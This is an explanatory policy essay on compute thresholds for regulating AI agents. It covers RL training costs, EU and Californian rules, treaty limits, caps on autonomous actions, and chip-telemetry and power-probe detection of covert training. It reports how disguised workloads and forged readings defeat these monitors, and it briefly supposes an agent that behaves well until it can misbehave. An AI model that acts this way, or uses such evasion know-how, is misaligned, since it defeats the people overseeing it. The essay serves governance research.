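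Together AI lists several experiments that failed, including RL on other collections of tasks and on versions of the model that had first learned from a stronger model's rollouts. The whole project therefore used more compute than the final run. Later users don't have to repeat any of this work, because the finished weights are free to download from the model's page, Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, under a licence that allows almost any use.

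### Smaller runs in 2026

Open projects from 2026 suggest that DeepSWE was not unusually cheap. Some of them used far less.

| Run | Model size | Hardware and time | Chip-hours | Most FLOP possible | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | 64 H100s, 6 days | 9,216 | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.33% |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, agentic coding | 32 billion | 256 H100s, about 16 hours | About 4,100 | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.15% |
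| *Context-Aware RL*, agentic tasks | 8 billion | 4 H200s, about 72 hours | About 288 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.01% |

The second row comes from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which reports six such runs with different settings. All six together could have used at most 0.9% of the European threshold. The third row comes from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which uses open models. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed.

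At the low end, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports training models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to make and use tools, which took 36 to 72 hours on a single workstation card. He and colleagues don't give chip-hours in their main results, but they used only about 6,000 tasks to raise a 9-billion-parameter model from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Their model came a year after DeepSWE's and was less than a third of its size, yet it scored considerably higher in one attempt, although it also started from a much higher score.

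Some researchers are now testing whether AI agents can run this kind of training themselves. One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives an agent 12 hours and four of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or 48 chip-hours, to turn an existing model into a coding agent with RL. An agent given that much compute still may not produce a good result.

The hardware figures also show why counting RL compute separately would not identify agents. In *Context-Aware RL*, training one 8-billion-parameter model on agentic tasks took 72 hours on four chips, and so did training another on questions about images. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, teaching a 32-billion-parameter model to reason without tools took about 44 hours on 256 chips, nearly three times as long as the paper's agentic run, so a regulator who knew only the FLOP would have picked the model without tools as the likelier agent.

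### What the large developers spend

Commercial developers, however, have been increasing RL compute very quickly, well past the roughly 1% of pre-training compute that was typical of fine-tuning in the 2024 data. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that RL training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. The paper also cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase between two generations of xAI's Grok.

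Cursor has gone much further. For a coding model released in February 2026, it scaled RL twentyfold on the same base model as its predecessor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) claims that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model had. For the later Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went to "additional training and RL", which includes continued pre-training on code before RL. If the total includes the original training of Kimi K2.5, as the wording suggests, the finished model took nearly seven times as much compute as its base. At that ratio, any base model trained with more than 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the European threshold, provided that the law counts all the added compute.

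Cursor's figures are the company's claims about its own product, and they don't include totals in FLOP. Cursor also starts with another developer's base model and has good reason to spend its own money on post-training. The leading laboratories pay for both stages and may divide their compute differently, so a share of 85% may not be typical.

The evidence about OpenAI is indirect. In November 2026 the company published a measure of how well its successive base models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Base models began improving again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly a measurement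 artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data. Even if Mowshowitz is right about where the gains came from, the graph doesn't show where the compute went.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses scaling laws fitted to small models to estimate the best way to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Performance changes little near the optimum, so the exact numbers matter less than the upward trend. Commercial models are far larger, so extending the trend to them is uncertain.

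### How far more compute helps

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* proposes an S-shaped curve for the score R that a model reaches after RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, three times C_mid gives 75% of the possible gain and nine times gives 90%. The ceiling depends on the training method, so a better method can reach scores that a worse one won't reach with any amount of compute.

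*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most runs end long before the plateau. In that range, a simpler rule fits well, with each doubling of RL compute adding the same number of points. Both curves almost perfectly match the data used to fit them. Predictions for up to twice as much compute were also reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning.

RL compute predicts results less well in coding and planning than in mathematics, which is a problem for regulators because coding and planning are closer to what agents do. Epoch AI also describes the data on RL scaling as limited and thinks developers have probably become much more efficient at RL since o1 and o3. If so, older curves overstate the compute needed today.

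### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a language model anything new. Some think the base model can already produce the right sequence of actions but rarely does, and RL makes it do so more often. Others think RL gives the model abilities it did not have.

A common test compares a model's average score and its best score in K attempts, before and after RL. If RL only draws out existing abilities, the average should rise while the best-of-K score stays about the same for large K, because the base model would have found those solutions with enough tries. If RL adds abilities, both scores should rise.

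Cursor's technical report cites five papers that argue RL mostly concentrates a model's outputs on solutions it could already produce, sometimes making its answers less varied. The GRPO formula gives this view some support, since a group of rollouts that all fail has no effect on the weights. Together AI ran into this problem with two other collections of programming tasks. The model often failed every attempt at a task, and training brought little improvement.

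The quality of the base model also seems to matter a good deal. Cursor gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then trained them with identical RL. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

But when Cursor trained Composer 2 itself, both the average score and the best-of-K score rose throughout RL on tasks kept out of training. Cursor concludes that RL expanded the range of problems the model could solve, at least in this setting. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports smaller gains. After RL on software repair, the average rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with one scaffold, and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 55.2% to 57.4%. Epoch AI also believes that RL can make a model capable of tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference.

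Best-of-K scores for small K can't show whether RL gave a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and RL raises this to 10%. The chance of at least one success in four independent attempts rises from about 4% to 34%, even though the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem too if given a thousand attempts. To show that RL added a new ability, an experimenter would have to give the base model a very large number of attempts and see them all fail.

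AlphaGo Zero is also a clear case of RL creating abilities, since it never trained on any human games. So the disagreement is about language models, which begin RL with a great deal of knowledge, and about the amounts of RL developers currently use.

For long tasks, the difference between the two accounts nearly disappears. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises that figure to 99%, the model succeeds more than a third of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, so one could say it already had the ability, but for anyone using the model or worried about it, the ability is new. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, which makes the contrast less extreme, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long task.

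The answer still matters for how a government regulates base models. If RL mostly draws out existing abilities, the base model is the right thing to test, and its training compute remains a reasonable guide to what later developers can get out of it. Evaluators would have to try hard to bring those abilities out, and whoever releases the weights should expect other people to do so. If RL adds abilities, tests on the base model can miss them entirely, and some duties would have to fall on whoever does the RL. A threshold on total training compute might catch an RL run as large as Cursor's, but it would not catch one the size of DeepSWE's on a model well below the threshold.

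On either account, it makes sense as a precaution for evaluators to do a modest amount of agentic RL on a base model before its developer releases it, and then test the result. At $2 per chip-hour, the final DeepSWE run would cost about $18,000, although the environments and failed experiments would add to that. The test would reveal many abilities the model already had. If RL also adds new abilities, the result would be only a lower bound on what the model could do with more training, since a later developer could train it for longer.

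## Attempts to repair the threshold

A modest amount of reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent while barely increasing its training compute, and an operator can build an agent from a model without adding any. To repair the threshold, lawmakers and researchers have proposed counting more of the training, lowering the limit, or using a different measure.

The translation company and the shop company rent the same 10²⁵-FLOP model, so comparing them is a good way to test a proposed repair. A repair that puts duties on more models may be worthwhile, but it gives a regulator information about agency only if it treats the two companies differently because one runs an agent and the other a service.

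| Repair | What it adds to the net | Separates the two companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Count later training | Heavily post-trained models | No |
| Treat a heavy modifier as a new provider | Companies that retrain other people's models on a large scale | Only if one of them trains far more than the other |
| Lower the limits, or limit post-training separately | Many smaller models and runs | No |
| Lower the limit for models trained to reason at length | Reasoning models | No |
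| Count inference | Heavy users of any kind | Yes, but often the wrong way round |
| Test capability | Capable models that were cheap to train | No |
| Use company revenue | Large companies | Only by size |
| Limit autonomous actions | Operators of agents | Yes |

### Counting later training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already counts later training toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. To reach the threshold, the example model's developer would need to add another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2,700 times the most that DeepSWE's RL run can have used. If later training made up 85% of the total, the share Cursor claims for Composer 2.5, the model would still reach only 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

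The shop company is even less likely to have duties. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. The natural reading excludes a company that adds a little RL to somebody else's model, although the wording leaves some room for argument.

A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, regardless of how much compute the modification added. That could cover a small RL run that made the model a much better agent. But a large developer decides for itself what counts as substantial, and the law only requires it to describe how it decides.

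An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become a distinct covered model. That threshold was about 900 times the maximum for DeepSWE's fine-tuning. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

The European rule depends on who does the training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run belongs to the same model, and the provider must keep track of the total compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, any other company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training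 compute. The new provider's duties are generally limited to the modification, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

For the example model, one-third of the original training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the shop company could repeat the DeepSWE run about a hundred times and remain an ordinary customer. The law firm Freshfields describes a fallback for modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The lower threshold, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is almost exactly the most that DeepSWE could have used, so the run would still fall just below it.

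Because the rules separate providers from modifiers, the same training near the threshold can require notification or not, depending on who does it. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then does 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP of RL on it. The total passes 10²⁵, so the developer must notify the Commission. If a customer downloads the weights from before the RL and does the same RL, neither of them has to notify the Commission, because the customer added about 1% to the model's training compute.

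Cursor would easily pass the one-third test if its claim about Composer 2.5 is right. So would a translation company that used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on legal texts. The Californian count and the European test are both sensible ways to stop a developer from splitting one big training effort into pieces. But they measure the amount of training, and a company can do a lot of training for a service and very little for an agent.

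### Treaty limits

If the existing limits are too high to catch a run like DeepSWE's, a government could lower them. The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. As Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) summarizes the draft, it would:

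- prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP
- require declaration, approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

The draft would also require monitoring of hardware from 16 H100 chips upwards.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these numbers with three other proposals from 2025: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

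| Proposal | Prohibited training | Licensed or monitored training | Post-training | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP | Monitored from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, prohibited above 10¹⁹ |
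| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, prohibited above 10²⁰ |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit the example model outright, eliminating both the translation service and the shop agent. This fits the treaty's purpose of preventing very capable models from existing, but it would not help a regulator who wanted to keep Drexler's services and control the agents.

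Suppose instead that the two companies use a permitted model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The shop company could then train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP of RL. DeepSWE's run used at most a third of that, and probably less than 10²² FLOP, so the company might not even have to declare a run like it as a training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL would have exceeded the limit, at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, if it used 3.75% as much compute as a pre-training run of somewhat over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (The treaty would have prohibited its base model anyway.) The post-training limit would therefore have stopped the wrong model, since R1-Zero learned to reason without tools, while DeepSWE learned to work as a programming agent.

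The hardware rule catches more. Monitoring begins at 16 H100s, and DeepSWE used 64, although the agentic run in *Context-Aware RL* used only four chips and would still fall below the limit. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and more than two months for 10²³, so the chip limit and the FLOP limits are roughly consistent. The rule can also cover chips that are only running a finished model, because it applies to hardware. But one H100 at full speed could process the shop agent's entire 25 million tokens in less than an hour and a half, although a model this size needs the memory of several chips.

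Low limits also make enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. Tracking new chips from the factory still works at this scale, but finding existing chips that are hidden does not.

### A lower limit for reasoning models

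Ord suggests two thresholds. The higher one would cover any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training. The lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, would apply only to models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This is more targeted than lowering the threshold for all models, because it would cover DeepSeek-R1 without covering every chatbot of the same size.

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the example model is covered only if its developer has trained it to reason at length. Either way, its coverage is the same for both companies. Agents benefit from training for long reasoning, so such training may be weak evidence that people will use a model for agents, but people with hard mathematics problems benefit from it too. Agents also don't strictly need it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed best at running a shop in Backlund and Petersson's test, came out before Anthropic's first reasoning model.

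Ord acknowledges that the rule would be more complex and have fewer bright lines. Someone would have to decide how much reasoning training is enough, and most leading models now have some.

### Counting inference

Unlike training compute, inference compute can differ between two customers of the same model, but it is often higher for a service than for an agent. The shop agent uses about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in its whole run. A translation office that handles 10,000 contracts of the usual length uses 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than twice as much.

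Measuring the compute of each request separately doesn't help. If the agent's 25 million tokens are spread over 2,000 messages, each message takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is only twice as much as translating a 2,000-word contract and less than translating a 5,000-word one. The agent stands out only when somebody adds up all the requests for one task, which requires knowing which requests belong to it.

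Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that inference compute is a poor basis for rules on advanced agents. Researchers know much less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the gain depends heavily on the task and the model. Several operators can also run the same agent separately on the same problem. This makes it more likely that one of them solves the problem and that one finds a harmful shortcut, even though no single operator uses much inference compute.

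His other two reasons concern where a run begins and ends. An agent can store its results for later use, perhaps by a different agent that has no record of where they came from. An agent can also keep learning. It might find a good sequence of steps through a long search, then train its own model to produce the whole sequence at once. It can then do more with less inference, and the boundary between training and inference mostly disappears.

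The problem of stored results seems most serious for the shop agent, since it keeps notes and databases for months. Osogami's point about continual learning matters less for agents whose weights stay fixed.

Ord objected that a threshold including inference would regulate uses rather than objects. That is a drawback for regulating capable models but an advantage for identifying agents. However, inference compute measures the volume of use, so a very busy service and an agent pursuing a very ambitious goal can use the same amount.

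### Capability and company size

Regulators could test a model's capabilities directly instead of relying on training compute, as the EU AI Act already allows. Under the Act, a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to meet the underlying test, which is whether its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as R1, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII, include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

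Designation is a better way to find models that would make good agents, but it still applies to the model. If the European Commission designates the example model, both companies are renting a designated model. The developer also could not avoid classification by restricting the model to translation. The Commission says in the guidelines that existing or planned mitigations are no reason to exempt a model, because the capabilities remain.

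The guidelines exempt models that can only do a narrow set of tasks. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech does not count as a general-purpose model, and one trained only to translate would probably be exempt too. So would a model that only plays chess or video games, even though it chooses every move itself. The exemption depends on the breadth of a model's abilities and has little to do with its autonomy.

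Company size is much easier to check. California and New York already use revenue to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties, but only after a model has passed the compute threshold, so the revenue test narrows the group that the threshold already covers. Used alone, a revenue test would put duties on a large translation company and none on a two-person company running shop agents. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

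### Limits on autonomous action

Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take without human supervision. In the simplest version, an agent may take T consecutive actions if there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, it must finish, stop, or continue under human supervision. A regulator would choose which actions count. An email or a payment probably would count, but a token of private reasoning would not.

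Before release, the developer or deployer would submit the set of actions the agent may take by itself, the maximum number it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

Here the two companies finally give different answers. The translation company would list reading a file and returning a file, with a limit of perhaps two actions. The shop company would list writing to strangers, searching the web and changing prices, with a limit in the hundreds or thousands. If the shop company also let the agent make payments without approval, it would have to add that to the list, even though the amount of compute would be the same.

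The number alone could be misleading. A service that translates a 300-page book page by page takes hundreds of steps in an order fixed by a programmer, while an agent could do a great deal of damage with one action by running a program it has written. The list of permitted actions would help a regulator interpret the number, but only if the list is specific, because an entry such as "run any code" covers almost everything.

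A deeper problem with the evidence requirement is that nobody can test every sequence of actions. With only ten possible actions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20. A regulator would have to accept a sample, and the argument from T − 1 to T would be weak where failures are rare or where an agent behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Repeating the argument could also raise the limit one step at a time, with each increase looking harmless. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy.

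When several agents work together, he would count their actions jointly, but he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. He also concedes that malicious operators could get around the rule, and relies on legal penalties to deter them. The submission is therefore a good way to learn about honest companies' agents, but regulators would need other evidence to check it.

### Thresholds as a first filter

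Like Heim and Koessler, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls for treating a training-compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and for a way to update it. Supporters of these thresholds never claimed that one would be sufficient on its own. On this view, catching the translation service is not a serious failure, because further scrutiny can clear it.

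Ruiloba Portilla's data supports using compute this way. He wrote the analysis in his own name as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance programme, comparing published test results for models trained with different amounts of compute. At any given inference budget, those trained with more scored higher. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10²⁵ needed about 111,000.

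Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, although the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders. Ord's rule of thumb implies almost exactly the same ratio, since 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.4. They disagree about how far inference can replace training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off after a certain number of tokens, so he doubts that inference could raise a 10²⁴ model to the level of a 10²⁷ one.

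The analysis covers few benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, and leaves out repeated attempts. It also relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models. Its most interesting comparison for agents is between two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. But on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. This is only one pair of models, but customer service is closer to running a shop than answering science questions is.

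Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, thinks thresholds fail even as a guide to capability. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that developers want to use less compute even without regulation because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to. Banking law, by contrast, can apply stricter rules to bigger banks because banks generally want to grow anyway. He also mentions that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged existing open models into better ones with very little computation.

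Ball thinks governments face a bad choice. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the most advanced models, they regulate only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would accept reporting requirements at the frontier but would otherwise replace thresholds with existing law, technical standards and better safety testing.

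He is right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The incentive to use less compute seems less damaging at the top of the market, where a developer that finds a more efficient method can use the compute it saves to train a stronger model. Ruiloba Portilla's results also suggest that compute still sorts models by capability fairly well. Regular updates would help keep the threshold current. European law lets the Commission make them, while California requires only a yearly recommendation to the legislature on whether to change the definitions.

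Neither Ball's criticism nor this reply helps with agents, because the difficulty there comes after the filter. A first filter may raise false alarms but must not miss models, because nobody re-examines the ones it lets through. This favors a low threshold if the aim is to find every model that could support a capable agent. A low threshold produces a long list of models, and the closer examination then has to establish which customers are running agents on them. That information can't come from testing the models, only from the operators, the companies that serve the models, or the machines that run them.

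## What chip telemetry reveals about a workload

AI chips constantly record telemetry, which includes measurements of their power draw, temperature and memory use. Telemetry appeals to people who design AI rules because it gives clues about what a machine is doing without exposing prompts, data or model weights. In 2026, researchers used it to recognize training with high accuracy. The main studies did not try to recognize agents, which is a different problem.

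### Why training leaves a trace

Training includes a backward pass, which inference skips and which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Every operation uses energy, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can spread the work over a longer time but can't skip the backward pass and still train the model in the usual way.

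A training step ends with the optimizer update, in which the chip changes the weights. During this update, it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips briefly. The forward pass, backward pass and update repeat over thousands of steps, which gives a training run a regular rhythm.

Inference has no backward pass or weight update, but it has two stages of its own. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle, waiting for data from memory.

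Prefill can look a lot like training at any one moment. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workloads, chosen to be hard to classify, on one type of chip, including prefill and image recognition in large batches (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to follow the chip's activity over time.

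### The chip's own counters

Rahman works at MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty that would restrict training above certain limits but allow inference. Enforcing it would require telling the two apart on somebody else's hardware. He and Tajdari, who is at the University of Virginia, wanted to see how much they could learn from readings already provided by Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI.

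They took nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the host computer. Taking these readings doesn't measurably slow the chip.

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or an idle machine. Software cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window. A random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, then learned which statistics were associated with training.

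On the 1,396 runs that produced at least five readings, the detector separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training runs and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. How many lawful users such an error rate would affect depends on how common training is. About 62% of the runs were training, so labelling every run as training would have been about 62% accurate.

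The method also transferred well between chips. Rahman and Tajdari left each of nine GPU models out of the detector's training data in turn, then tested the detector on ordinary workloads on the omitted model. Accuracy stayed above 99% for all nine. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference. They also compared the chip's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall for 49 runs on a desktop computer. On ordinary workloads, each extra watt in the chip's readings corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the plug, so the readings were accurate when nobody tampered with them.

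Disguising a workload lowers the detection rate. In the worst case, the rate falls to 42.6% for a detector trained on other disguises and to 0% for one trained only on ordinary workloads.

The experiments used at most eight GPUs in a single machine, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognize, because chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive patterns. That is plausible, and their results with several GPUs support it, but they did not test it across multiple machines.

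### A probe on the power cable

The machine's owner controls the software that reads the chip's counters, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the chip from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time, at about ten million samples a second.

The dataset contains 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of fine-tuning. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers and copying memory. The detector labelled recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Always choosing the most common label would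 have been 55% accurate.

The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, so a real monitor might not need such a fast recorder.

In the "inference" recordings, the models only read inputs of 512 tokens, as in prefill, and never generated text. The translation service and the shop agent both generate text, so the experiment provides little evidence of how either would look in normal use.

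Some evidence already suggests that the choice of workloads matters. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings of an H200. The detector with disguised training in its training data labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4% of them. Kimpson recorded at a much lower sampling rate and used a much smaller model, so these results may not apply elsewhere, but an inspector could not have predicted from the detectors themselves which result each would give.

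### Looking inside inference

WAVE, a system from 2026, measures activity within inference using much more detailed counters, which record the work of each small program that runs on the chip. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests of whether a model in use is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. A customer who pays for a large model could use such a test to check that the provider isn't running a smaller one.

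According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, but collecting its measurements makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. That slowdown is acceptable for an occasional check but not for continuous monitoring.

Even if the check cost nothing, it would give the same result for the two companies that rent the 100-billion-parameter model, because both run the same model.

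### Checking work against a declaration

A regulator could instead require operators to declare what their chips do and then look for undeclared work. Kimpson tested this approach with a current probe on one H200. He recorded the chip's current while it ran a small language model in prefill and in decode, and while it was idle. A detector learned the patterns of these three declared states and raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling them. It needed no examples of training workloads, although an inspector would need some to check that the alarm worked.

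On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 periods of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, usually within about three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate for a busy service is very uncertain.

The reference recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson took a short reference from a single session, the check flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days, although the work was the same. The monitor can also miss training if the reference is incomplete or the operator has tampered with it. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with known training. A company that serves many models under varying loads would have to declare and record far more than three kinds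 of work.

Under this approach, a company could declare that it only translates documents, but the monitor can't detect what the documents say or what the output is for. It detects prefill, decode and idleness from the current, and the shop agent produces the same three patterns. An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI work set off the alarm just as training did.

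### Measuring the amount of computation

A regulator who wanted to limit inference compute might hope to measure it with an electricity meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how well that could succeed. They write a machine's power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling. Calculating F from the meter reading requires knowing both r and P₀. But r depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these and the meter measures none of them, so a few energy-intensive operations can produce the same reading as many efficient ones.

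β is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, divided by the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip runs faster in some other formats. The worst case assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, but a schedule built for the study could still hide at least 0.41 of the full capacity in the declared format.

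If the inspector can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, and the rules restrict the operator in other ways, β falls to as little as 0.059. A power meter alone is therefore a poor basis for a limit on inference compute. A meter combined with strict declarations could be quite good, but it would still measure only the amount of work, not its purpose.

### What the detectors depend on

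Rahman and Tajdari say their detection results hold against an operator who owns the hardware only if the monitor reads the counters from a source the operator can't alter, the readings reach the inspector over an authenticated channel, and nobody can replace the monitoring software. An external probe avoids most of these requirements but needs physical access to the hardware.

| Requirement | Needed for | Available in 2026? |
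|---|---|---|
| Readings that the operator can't forge | Chip counters | Not if the operator owns the machine |
| Authenticated channel to the inspector | Chip counters | Partly: the Nvidia H100 has keys built in at manufacture and supports remote checks of its own state |
| Monitoring software that the operator can't replace | Chip counters | Partly: the H100 verifies its own firmware at start-up, but that doesn't cover a separate monitoring program |
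| Access to the power cables | External probe | Suitable probes are on sale, but requiring them would need new rules |

The H100 details come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review that rates how close 20 proposed mechanisms are to practical use. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software with enough access can reach them through the chip's firmware. Purpose-built metering inside the chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Kimpson and colleagues write that two safeguards against a dishonest owner, tamper-resistant ways to read the counters and verified monitoring firmware, "do not yet exist".

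Cloud computing is an easier case because customers normally control only the software running on the chips they rent, while the cloud company controls the machines and can collect the readings itself. Ansari rates workload classification as usable now in cooperative settings like this, so a cloud company could use it to look for undeclared training by its customers without waiting for new chips. A government that didn't trust the cloud company would still need the missing hardware.

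Trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of a chip that make confidential computing possible, might eventually fill some of the gap. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks they could be a robust way to monitor AI while protecting users' privacy, but is unsure whether their security assumptions are acceptable for this purpose. Ansari proposes a lower standard than perfect security, under which the equipment would have to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, but not necessarily prevent it.

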